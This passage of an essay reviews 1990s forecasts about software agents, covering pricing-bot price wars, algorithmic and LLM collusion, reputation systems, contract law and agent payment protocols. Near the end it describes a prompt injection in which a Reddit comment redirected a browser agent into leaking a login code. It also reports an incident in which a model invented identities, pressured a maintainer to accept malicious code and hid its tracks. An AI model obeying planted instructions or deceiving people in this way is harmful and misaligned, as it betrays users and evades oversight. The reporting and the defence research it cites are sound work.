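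The claim was wrong for the 1990s. Kasbah's agents could not read a description, follow the news or understand why a buyer might want a different edition of a book. In his thesis, Chavez listed describing goods among the problems that would decide whether the system became useful. Trust does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since 719 people joined the trial at MIT and then waited for matches that seldom came. Technology was less of an obstacle where goods were standard. In an experiment at IBM, Rajarshi Das, James Hanson, Jeffrey Kephart and Gerald Tesauro (2001) had people and agents trade in the same kind of market as Kasbah's, and the agents consistently made more money than the people.

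Anthropic's employees also seem to contradict the idea that an agent must be predictable. They let a language model make binding deals for them, although nobody can foresee what it will say during a negotiation, and 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. However, they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, and most of the items were cheap. They were also trading with colleagues they would see again, so, like the visitors in 1996, they had little reason to fear that the other side would not deliver.

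Outside such trials, trust is now a serious obstacle. Only about a quarter of Americans say they would trust generative AI with a payment. This is closer to what Chavez and colleagues predicted, but their claim remains undecided for today's agents because distrust is hard to separate from technical faults. Someone who refuses to use an agent that takes the first offer, or that a customer can talk into selling at a loss, is reacting to a weakness in the technology. To test the claim, researchers would need to offer ordinary shoppers an agent with a proven record of good deals and see how many still refused to use it.

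## Pricing agents and the price wars they were expected to start

Kasbah's agents negotiated every sale separately. Researchers at IBM expected most agents to trade faster by posting prices that buyers could accept or reject, and changing them whenever the market changed. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) gives the example of a program that buys 100 search results while looking for reviews of Beethoven recordings. The program needs a price within a fraction of a second, so it has no time to haggle.

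The IBM group forecast that within a decade, by about 2010, billions of agents would be buying and selling information with people and one another. It expected shopping agents to make buyers so sensitive to price that sellers would leave pricing to agents, because no human could keep millions of prices up to date. The online shop Books.com already used a simple pricing agent that looked up a book's price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and charged slightly less than the lowest. The group warned that if many sellers used such programs, they could fall into repeated price wars.

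### One turn of the cycle

In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) had worked out how far prices would fall in such a war. Their model resembles Varian's example of the CD shops, except that buyers who don't compare prices choose a seller at random instead of having a regular one. Those who do compare prices use shopping agents.

Suppose two sellers, A and B, each pay $0.50 per unit, and no buyer will pay more than $1.00. Of every 100 buyers, 50 choose a seller at random, so each seller gets 25 of them. The other 50 are bargain hunters who all go to the cheaper seller, who therefore serves 75 buyers. At a price of p, the cheaper seller earns 75 × (p − 0.50).

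The dearer seller does best at the full $1.00, where it earns 25 × 0.50 = $12.50. As with the CDs, undercutting is worthwhile only while it earns more than that:

75 × (p − 0.50) > 12.50, so p > 0.50 + 12.50 ÷ 75 ≈ 0.67

If the sellers take turns and undercut by one cent, this happens:

| A's price | B's price | Reason for the latest move |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.99 | B earns $36.75 by undercutting, or $25 by matching A |
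| $0.98 | $0.99 | A earns $36.00 by undercutting, or $12.50 by staying at $1.00 |
| ... | ... | The sellers keep undercutting each other |
| $0.68 | $0.67 | B earns $12.75 by undercutting, or $12.50 at $1.00 |
| $1.00 | $0.67 | A would earn only $12.00 at $0.66, so it returns to $1.00 |
| $1.00 | $0.99 | B can now charge 32 cents more and still be the cheaper seller |

The last row is the same as the first, so the price war starts again. With S sellers, cost c, buyers' limit v and a share w of random buyers, the turning point is c + w(v − c) ÷ (w + (1 − w)S). More sellers or a larger share of bargain hunters bring it closer to cost.

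Sellers can still profit during a price war of this kind. In the example, the lower price averages about $0.83 over a cycle, and the goods cost $0.50.

### Three pricing rules

Greenwald and Kephart simulated five sellers and 1,000 buyers with the same cost and limit as in the example, but made 75 per cent of the buyers bargain hunters. They compared three pricing rules:

| Rule | What the agent needs to know | What prices did | Each seller's profit per 100 units sold in the whole market |
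|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a random price from a distribution calculated with game theory | The mix of buyers and the number of sellers | Varied, but were often low | $2.55 |
| Choose the best price given what rivals charge now | The mix of buyers and every rival's price | Fell from $1.00 to about $0.53, then jumped back, over and over | $5.15 |
| Keep moving the price in one direction until profit falls, then reverse | Only its own profit | Rose close to $1.00 and mostly stayed there | $8.41 |

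If every seller had charged $1.00, as in a perfect cartel, each would have earned $10. The trial-and-error agents came closest to that profit, though they had the least information. When one of them cut its price but stayed above a rival's, it won no extra customers and earned less, so it raised its price again. Its rival could then charge more too. Price wars between these agents required a lucky sequence of moves, and small accidents ended them.

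Kephart and colleagues had good reason not to expect this to last. In a later version of the model, an agent that chose the best price against four trial-and-error agents earned 78 per cent more than it would have by following their rule. Each of the others would have the same reason to switch. Once all five had switched, they would be in a permanent price war and earn 13 per cent less than they did at the start.

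### Agents that look ahead

A seller might not undercut if it could foresee that its rival would retaliate. The IBM group gave agents this foresight with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions pay off in the long run. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge in response to each price its rival might be charging. Each entry estimates the profit that would follow, with later profits counting for less. After every move, the agent updates one entry:

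new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit just earned + d × best estimate for the new situation)

The value a controls how fast the agent learns, and d sets how much weight it gives to future profits. If a is 0.1, d is 0.5, the old estimate is 0.20, the profit is 0.12 and the best estimate for the new situation is 0.22, the new estimate is 0.18 + 0.1 × (0.12 + 0.11) = 0.203.

These experiments had two sellers whose goods cost nothing to supply, and a cartel would have made the most profit at a price of 0.50. Against a rival that always chose the price with the highest immediate profit, the learning agent joined in the price war until the rival's price fell below about 0.20, then cut its own price to 0.04. The rival returned to 0.50, and the learning agent could start undercutting it again. Ending the price war early increased both sellers' profits by about a fifth.

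When both agents learned and gave enough weight to future profits, prices never fell below 0.44, and together the agents earned about 97 per cent of what a cartel would have. *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots* (Kephart and Tesauro, 2000) showed that such a pair never fully converged. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2000) found that even the smallest amount of looking ahead could reduce price wars.

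### Price cuts and resets on real marketplaces

Automatic pricing did become common. In a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015 (cited in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*).

The closest real-world test of IBM's cycle is Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, which uses data from online sellers. Firms that started using repricing software cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and prices in their markets fell by about 10 per cent, as in the first half of the cycle. The software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to follow, and these worked. IBM's simplest agents raised their prices only when undercutting stopped being profitable, but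 the companies designed their resets to avoid reaching that point.

Simple rules can also push prices up without limit. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) gives the example of a book about flies that two sellers listed on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

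The IBM group also predicted that sellers would race to change their prices more often, because the seller that did so most often earned the most. It expected pricing agents to send shopping sites so many requests for rivals' prices that the sites would have to charge for answers or collapse. Sellers did race to reprice faster, and one repricing company advertised that it reacted to competitors within 90 seconds. But the requests caused no such overload, at least on Amazon, the largest marketplace, which lets sellers' programs look up prices with a simple query.

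### Slow retailers and German petrol stations

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers of these products. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

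In Brown and MacKay's explanation, a retailer that can change its price only on Sundays gains little by cutting it, because the fast retailers will respond within hours. It keeps its price high, so the fast retailers can charge more and still undercut it, without any collusion. They estimate from their model that this raised average prices by 5 per cent compared with a market where all five retailers set prices at the same time. They observed the price differences, but the 5 per cent depends on the model, and slow retailers may also be more expensive for reasons unrelated to software.

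The best field evidence that software can weaken competition comes from German petrol stations, which have to report their prices to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues did not know which stations used pricing software, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) infers adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. It counts a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed sharply within four weeks. The measures include how often the station changed its price each day and how quickly it reacted to rivals. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

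Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, which is just over a cent a litre for a station with a margin of 8 cents.

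The effect was much stronger where stations had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did. Adopters in these areas became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This looks like punishment for undercutting, as in a cartel. It doesn't prove that the programs learned to collude, because nobody outside the companies knows how they work or whether neighbouring stations bought the same program.

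### Does laboratory collusion carry over?

Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that learning agents can arrive at high prices by themselves. They used Q-learning, as IBM had, but let two agents simultaneously choose from 15 prices and remember both prices from the previous period. The agents could not communicate and knew nothing about the market. They ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a cartel would earn over normal competition.

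The agents had learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. When the researchers set the agents to give little weight to future profits, the extra profit fell to 16 per cent. In the setting they examined most closely, about a third of the runs ended in a repeating price cycle, but profits stayed high even in those.

The main objection is that the agents learn too slowly. With typical settings, they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if they change prices hourly and 590 days if they do so every minute. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, but few managers would let an agent set prices at random for months while it learned. *Artificial Collusion*, a rebuttal in the journal *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning agents still learn to collude too slowly to matter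 to a firm, and that collusion requires competitors to commit to the same algorithm.

The type of market matters too. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the products differed somewhat, so a small price cut did not win every customer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning methods against one another with identical products, where the cheaper seller takes the whole market. After ten million periods, prices were near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found that collusion can even help buyers. If searching takes shoppers a lot of time or effort, learning agents can coordinate on lower advertising bids, and the savings push prices below the competitive level.

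The German data suggest that something like the laboratory result can happen in practice, but petrol is an unusually easy case. The product is nearly identical everywhere, each station has few neighbours, and a public database shows every rival's price.

### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without a long training period, so the objection about time doesn't apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told two language-model agents to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion. Both quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and the researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

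Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the agents were told that a price cut could increase sales. They were higher when the agents were told again that the goal was long-term profit, and the agents then wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced the agent's notes with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about how to avoid the price wars that IBM had predicted is therefore one reason these agents keep prices high.

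*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well collusion among AI agents survives when sellers differ. Most of the tests used DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one that ignores the future | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
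| One patient agent and one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most online products have more than four sellers using different software, which suggests that collusion would often fail. However, Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so it is unclear how fragile collusion is. There is also little public data to check either result against. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but too recently to provide much.

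Bichler and colleagues found that the way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Agents that saw all past prices, including their rival's, and chose a price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 periods moved towards competition. When the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. This cycle resembled IBM's, but it kept both sellers' prices above cost.

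### What the law covers

Competition law clearly applies to people who agree to fix prices and use software to do it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to doing this in the United States.

Software that competitors share is harder to judge. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, and in November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that would stop it from using landlords' current private data to recommend rents to their competitors. A similar case against Las Vegas hotels failed. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the hotels had not restrained trade by separately licensing the same pricing software.

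Some states have passed their own laws. In 2025, New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing software in every industry, but it applies only when companies use the software as part of a conspiracy or someone coerces a business into adopting the recommended price.

None of these measures clearly applies to agents that independently learn to keep prices high. According to Clark and Ershov, most countries' laws would allow this, because authorities look for communication between competitors and there is none. They suggest that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish price cuts. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that such a test would have to cover the whole set-up, including the data the agent receives. Companies may also have to explain their software.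 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

A ban on collusion between programs would not help customers of Brown and MacKay's slow retailers. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that pricing software can raise prices without collusion, and that this problem needs its own policies.

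### Verdicts on IBM's forecast

| Part of the forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sellers use agents that change prices in response to rivals | Held |
| Billions of agents trade information with one another by about 2010 | Wrong |
| Agents that undercut one another fall into repeated price wars | Held on some online marketplaces, but resets limit the wars |
| Sellers race to change prices faster | Held for some sellers, while others still changed prices weekly |
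| Requests from pricing agents overload shopping sites unless the sites charge | Wrong |
| Agents that look ahead avoid price wars | Held in simulations; undecided in real markets |

IBM's researchers correctly described how a price war would work, and they never claimed that prices would collapse for good. Concern has since shifted to prices that stay high, a problem that two of their own results suggested. The trial-and-error agents earned 84 per cent of a cartel's profit, and the pair of learning agents earned 97 per cent. Greenwald and Kephart called the first result "tacit collusion" and remarked that it was not illegal because the agents did not communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on algorithmic collusion back to their work.

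They gave these results less weight partly because they saw the price war as the problem. Kephart and colleagues described the sellers in their main model as "somewhat hurt" by moderately low prices, and recommended machine learning as a way to reduce the cycles. Buyers fared better in that model. In another of the group's models they suffered too, because sellers competed to offer the most popular kind of information and neglected the rest.

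*Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My*, a 2001 policy paper, also cited the IBM simulations as a reason for caution about shopping agents, and suggested a "robot pricing protocol" to prevent harmful price wars. If competing sellers had agreed on such a protocol, they might well have been fixing prices.

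## Fraud, identity and reputation among agents

Forecasters in the 1990s expected agents to deal with strangers who would break their promises. In 1996 Hermans asked how anyone could be sure that an agent represented the person it claimed to represent. He also asked what would stop outsiders from reading an agent or running it for their own gain, and what would keep it from running up an "outrageous bill". He wanted users to know exactly how much authority they were handing over. He offered few answers, but other researchers were working on some.

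| Problem | How it could arise | Remedy proposed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Proving whom an agent represents | A program falsely claims to be buying for somebody | Telescript's authorities, backed by cryptographic proof |
| Hostile computers | A shop's computer reads a visiting agent's highest price or rewrites its code | Encrypted agents that a host could run without understanding them |
| Overspending | Several agents each spend the same money, as in the Kasbah trial | One budget for all of an owner's agents |
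| Broken deals | An owner refuses to pay the price the agent agreed | A complaints bureau, and later reputation scores |
| Unclear liability | An agent buys the wrong thing and nobody knows who must pay | Laws on contracts made by machines |

Chavez and colleagues saw that a shared budget would not be foolproof, because the owner could spend the same money in an ordinary shop. They also considered letting agents pay directly from the owner's card or digital cash. This would prevent an agent from promising money that the owner had already spent, but the agent would still need a spending limit.

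### Kasbah's complaints bureau

For the later version of Kasbah, which had no transaction centre, Chavez and colleagues planned a "Better Business Bureau", named after the American organisation that collects complaints about companies. Users would report people who broke their agreements, and could tell their agents to avoid anyone below a chosen level of trust.

Smith describes the rating system that the bureau had become by 1998. After each deal, the two owners rated each other from 0 to 5. They might consider whether the seller had described the item honestly, or whether the other person had tried to change the price at the handover. Everyone started with an average rating of 3, and after that a person's score was the mean of all ratings received. An agent would not negotiate with any agent whose owner scored below its cutoff.

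Anyone with an e-mail address could join, so a cheat whose score had fallen to 1 could open a new account and be back at 3. Smith admitted this, and also pointed out that the bureau kept one score for both buying and selling, so an excellent buyer could be a terrible seller and still look average. He thought the system was good enough for used books and CDs but could have "devastating results" with more valuable goods.

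### How Sporas updated a reputation

Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, presented a system called Sporas that removed the reward for starting again. New users begin at 0, the lowest possible score, and can rise to 3,000. Nobody can fall below a newcomer, so a cheat gains nothing by opening a new account. After each deal, the other party gives a rating from 0.1 (terrible) to 1 (perfect), and Sporas applies this rule:

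new reputation = old reputation + (1 ÷ θ) × Φ × rater's reputation × (rating − old reputation ÷ 3,000)

The final bracket compares the rating with the one Sporas predicts. A seller with 2,400 points has a predicted rating of about 0.8, so a rating of 0.7 lowers the score even though it is fairly good. The number θ sets how many recent ratings effectively count. The factor Φ makes very high scores change more slowly. For a reputation R, it equals 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^((3,000 − R) ÷ 330)), which is almost 1 for most users and 0.5 at the maximum.

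If θ is 10 and the seller has 2,400 points, Φ is about 0.86. A perfect rating from a buyer with 2,000 points would then add 1/10 × 0.86 × 2,000 × (1 − 0.8), or about 34 points, to the seller's score. The lowest rating from the same buyer would subtract 1/10 × 0.86 × 2,000 × (0.8 − 0.1), or about 120 points, which is roughly what three or four perfect ratings would add.

| Seller's reputation | Rater's reputation | Rating | Change |
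|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2,000 | 1.0 | +34 |
| 2,400 | 2,000 | 0.1 | −120 |
| 2,400 | 100 | 0.1 | −6 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.0 | +200 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row is the defence against fake accounts. A seller could create a hundred of them, but their praise would count for nothing until they had earned reputations of their own. Sporas also counted only the latest rating between any two users, so friends could not keep raising each other's scores with repeated praise. On eBay at the time, a seller's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, so a seller who cheated 20 of 100 customers could still gain 60 points.

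The same multiplication means that if everyone in a new marketplace starts at 0, no rating has any effect and no score can rise. Zacharia and Maes started the users in their first simulation at 300, but a real marketplace would need some other reason to trust its first members.

In that simulation of 100 users, the scores came close to users' true reliability after 1,603 ratings, or about 16 each. They were less accurate for unreliable users, the ones buyers most needed to avoid. One user with a true value of 1,458 had a score of 1,534, while another with a true value of 327 had a score of 692.

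A companion system, Histos, gave more weight to ratings from people the user trusted. Suppose Ann has rated Bob 1.0 and Carol 0.5, and they have rated a seller 0.9 and 0.6. Histos weights their ratings of the seller by Ann's ratings of them, which gives (1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.8, or 2,400 points. If no chain of ratings connects Ann to the seller, Histos uses Sporas instead.

### Why honest newcomers pay for other people's fraud

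Zacharia and Maes said the major limitation of Sporas was its harsh treatment of new users. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a market can hardly avoid treating new users harshly if people can change their names for free.

In their model, people meet at random and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everybody can see the history attached to a name, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new person.

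If people trust newcomers, a cheat can get a payoff of 2 in every round by changing names each time, while an honest trader gets only 1. This changes if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating in their first deal while the established trader cheats them. An established trader who cheats then gains 1 now, by getting 2 instead of 1, but loses 2 in the next deal, where a new name brings −1 instead of 1. Cheating is worthwhile only if the trader is more likely than not to leave the market before that deal.

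People could also trust all newcomers until somebody cheats, and then stop cooperating for good. In theory this keeps everyone honest, but a single mistyped key would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick showed that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" suggested two ways to make it harder for people to escape a bad reputation by changing names. A market could charge an entry fee, though this would exclude some honest people who could not afford it. Alternatively, a trusted organisation could give each person exactly one pseudonym per marketplace, using encryption so that nobody could connect the pseudonym with the person. Large marketplaces mostly collected sellers' bank details and identity documents instead. Since 2023, American law has required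 them to verify the identity of anyone who makes at least 200 sales totalling $5,000 or more in a year.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

Guttman and colleagues expected a trader's reputation to affect the price an agent would accept, or whether the agent would deal with that trader at all. People on eBay behaved much this way. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system, reported in *The value of reputation on eBay*. An established dealer sold matched lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more when he used his usual name.

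An earlier version, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues' *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2003), put the difference at 7.6 per cent and reported that one or two negative ratings did not lower the prices a new seller received. One possible explanation, based on Friedman and Resnick's argument, is that buyers already distrusted new names and so learned little from a bad rating. The experiment covered one dealer and one cheap product, so the percentage may not apply to cameras or cars.

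eBay's ratings were also suspiciously good. Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser (2002) found that more than 99 per cent of the ratings buyers left were positive. Buyers had reason to fear that a seller would retaliate against a bad one, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

Online reviews attracted fraud. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas (2016) found that the review site Yelp had filtered out about 16 per cent of its Boston restaurant reviews as suspicious. This is only a rough measure of fraud, since a filter removes some honest reviews and misses some fakes. Amazon reported that it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023.

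Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) observed the trade in fake reviews directly in private Facebook groups, where Amazon sellers offered refunds to people who bought a product and gave it five stars. The researchers followed about 1,500 of these products, whose ratings rose briefly, then fell after the sellers stopped paying. The share of one-star reviews grew, evidently because the products were worse than they had looked. This scheme would have been hard for Sporas to counter, because the reviewers were real customers who might have good reputations.

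### Refunds, escrow and where the money went

Reputation helps a buyer choose a seller, but it doesn't return the buyer's money if the sale goes wrong. Card companies and marketplaces provided that protection. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and cardholders can dispute a charge if the goods never arrive. In the early 2000s, the Chinese marketplace Taobao introduced escrow through Alipay, which held the buyer's payment until the goods arrived.

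The best evidence on how refunds and reputation interact comes from eBay, which began to guarantee most purchases in 2010. Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi and colleagues (2016) found that buyers then paid a smaller premium to sellers with eBay's top-rated badge. Sellers behaved better, and more bad sellers left the site. The researchers estimated that the guarantee raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 2.9 per cent. Refunds therefore replaced part of the protection that reputation had given buyers, and also helped honest newcomers.

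In most online fraud, criminals talked to their victims directly rather than going through shopping agents, since few people had an agent with access to their money. American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, including $5.7 billion to investment scams and almost $3 billion to people posing as officials, companies or relatives.

Advertising was the main exception, because criminals wrote programs that posed as human viewers. This was more profitable than impersonating other people's agents, which forecasters had worried about. In the Methbot scheme, which the security company White Ops exposed in 2016, rented servers simulated people watching video adverts on well-known sites. White Ops estimated the takings at $3 million to $5 million a day. American prosecutors later put the scheme's total takings at more than $7 million,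 which is a reason for caution about fraud estimates from companies that sell protection.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

Lawmakers dealt with part of the liability problem early, through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel, 2000), written by a member of the drafting committee, dates the act to the summer of 1999. UETA is a model law that has force only in states that adopt it, and every state except New York has done so. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. An agent can also make a contract with a person.

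UETA treats an agent as a tool. Whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, and the intention a contract requires comes from the person who programs and uses the machine. The drafters assumed that an agent would act only within its preset program, but they also foresaw agents that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to interpret the act accordingly.

The rules on mistakes are less helpful to someone who owns a shopping agent. Suppose a customer orders from a shop's automatic system and types 1,000 instead of 10. If the system gave no chance to correct the error, the customer can cancel the order, provided they report the error promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. But this right covers only a person's own mistake. If the customer's agent orders 1,000, and the two sides had not agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the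 ordinary law of mistake applies and the customer may have to pay. UETA gives the least help in the case Maes raised with *Wired*, where an agent buys something its owner did not want.

Courts elsewhere have also held owners responsible for their agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

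### Agents that obey what they read

The 1990s lists of threats to agents left out prompt injection. In the attacks they described, an attacker had to steal an agent's identity, read its memory or change its code, but a sentence in a product review can redirect a language-model agent. Lanier expected advertisers to bribe and hack agents, which came closest, but he did not say how.

In an August 2025 demonstration, researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Perplexity's Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, went to the user's e-mail account, and posted a login code where the attacker could read it.

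Such attacks now succeed much less often in tests. In August 2025, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent worked 23.6 per cent of the time without special defences and 11.2 per cent with them. By November, with a newer model and better defences, the rate was about 1 per cent against an attacker that kept trying different methods. Anthropic still called this a meaningful risk. If the same rate held on the open Web, an attack that reached 10,000 agents would succeed against about 100 of them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and attackers may find methods that the test did not include.

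*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which participants attempted 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3 per cent, and every model failed at least some of the time. An attacker who can try a hundred times therefore has a much better than 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Some defences do not depend on the model recognising an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) described an agent that fixes its steps from the owner's request before it reads anything untrusted. If the owner asked only for a comparison of three cameras, text on a camera's page cannot make the agent send an e-mail as an extra step. The agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for one without the defence. However, separating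 instructions from data does not help an agent identify false product claims or reviews.

### Agents that deceived strangers

Forecasters in the 1990s saw agents as possible victims of fraud or as tools of dishonest owners. In July 2026, agents deceived strangers without being told to. *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave to seven models. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the Internet.

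In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

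Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs. One agent also used prompt injection, planting instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. Another left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A reputation system would have had trouble tracking a program that used several names, or telling apart programs that shared a name.

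The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed Internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. In some runs, an error in the task also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but some agents behaved this way even when they could have solved the task properly. AISI could not at first tell whether the agents thought the people were real. That October, AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, though newer Claude models attacked less often.

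Anthropic has examined four other incidents from hacking tests in which Claude was wrongly told that it had no Internet access. None of the tests involved shopping, so the incidents cannot show how often a shopping agent would invent a customer or a reviewer. But they weaken the assumption, which underlies both reputation systems and UETA, that a person is behind each deception.

### Signed mandates and registered agents

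Payment companies now offer cryptographic proof of what an agent's owner has authorised. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed statements that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature.

Suppose a user wants a camera for at most $400. If the user is present for the purchase, the agent prepares a basket and the user signs a mandate for that exact camera and price. If the agent is to buy while the user is asleep, the user signs a different mandate in advance, specifying the kind of camera, the $400 limit and an expiry date. Another mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. With these records, it would be clear that a $600 purchase broke the user's instructions.

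Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, deals mainly with identity. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. Each signature applies to one shop and one page and expires quickly, so a thief cannot copy it and use it elsewhere. The shop learns whether the agent is browsing or paying, and can learn whether the customer already has an account. A separate Visa service enforces spending limits by giving the agent a substitute card number that works only within the owner's instructions.

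Visa's protocol can work on the ordinary checkout pages that most agents use, but only if the agent's maker adds the signatures. An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block for shops that don't want agents. Security companies such as Cheq also verify shopping agents, according to Angelo.

Neither protocol creates a general rule about who pays when an agent makes a mistake. For an American credit card, the position is roughly this:

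| What went wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card | The shop or the bank, apart from at most $50 |
| The goods never arrived or were not as described | Usually the shop, if the cardholder disputes the charge |
| The agent exceeded a signed limit | Unsettled, but the mandate is evidence for the owner |
| The agent bought a poor product within the limit | The owner, unless the shop accepts returns |

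These schemes are most vulnerable to prompt injection in the last row. If a false review leads an agent to pay $390 for a camera worth $150, every check still succeeds, because the agent is genuine, its owner signed the mandate and the price is below the limit. A low limit reduces the possible loss. Asking the owner to approve each basket gives them a chance to notice the problem, but removes much of the convenience of having an agent.

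### Verdicts on the five problems

Software has already run up the kind of outrageous bill Hermans described, though for a trading firm rather than a household. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight lacked adequate limits, which a rule already required.

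| Problem | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proving whom an agent represents | It mattered little until agents began to shop in the 2020s; the new remedies use signatures, as Telescript did | Right but late |
| Hostile computers reading or altering agents | Agents do not visit shops' computers, but shops' pages can redirect them or extract secrets | Right outcome by another mechanism |
| Agents overspending | Trading programs did so disastrously; shopping agents have limits but a short record | Held in finance; undecided for shopping |
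| Owners refusing to honour deals | Common enough among people for marketplaces to need ratings and refunds; few agents make deals with each other | Undecided for agents |
| Unclear liability | The law settled early that agents can make contracts, but not who pays for all their mistakes | Held |

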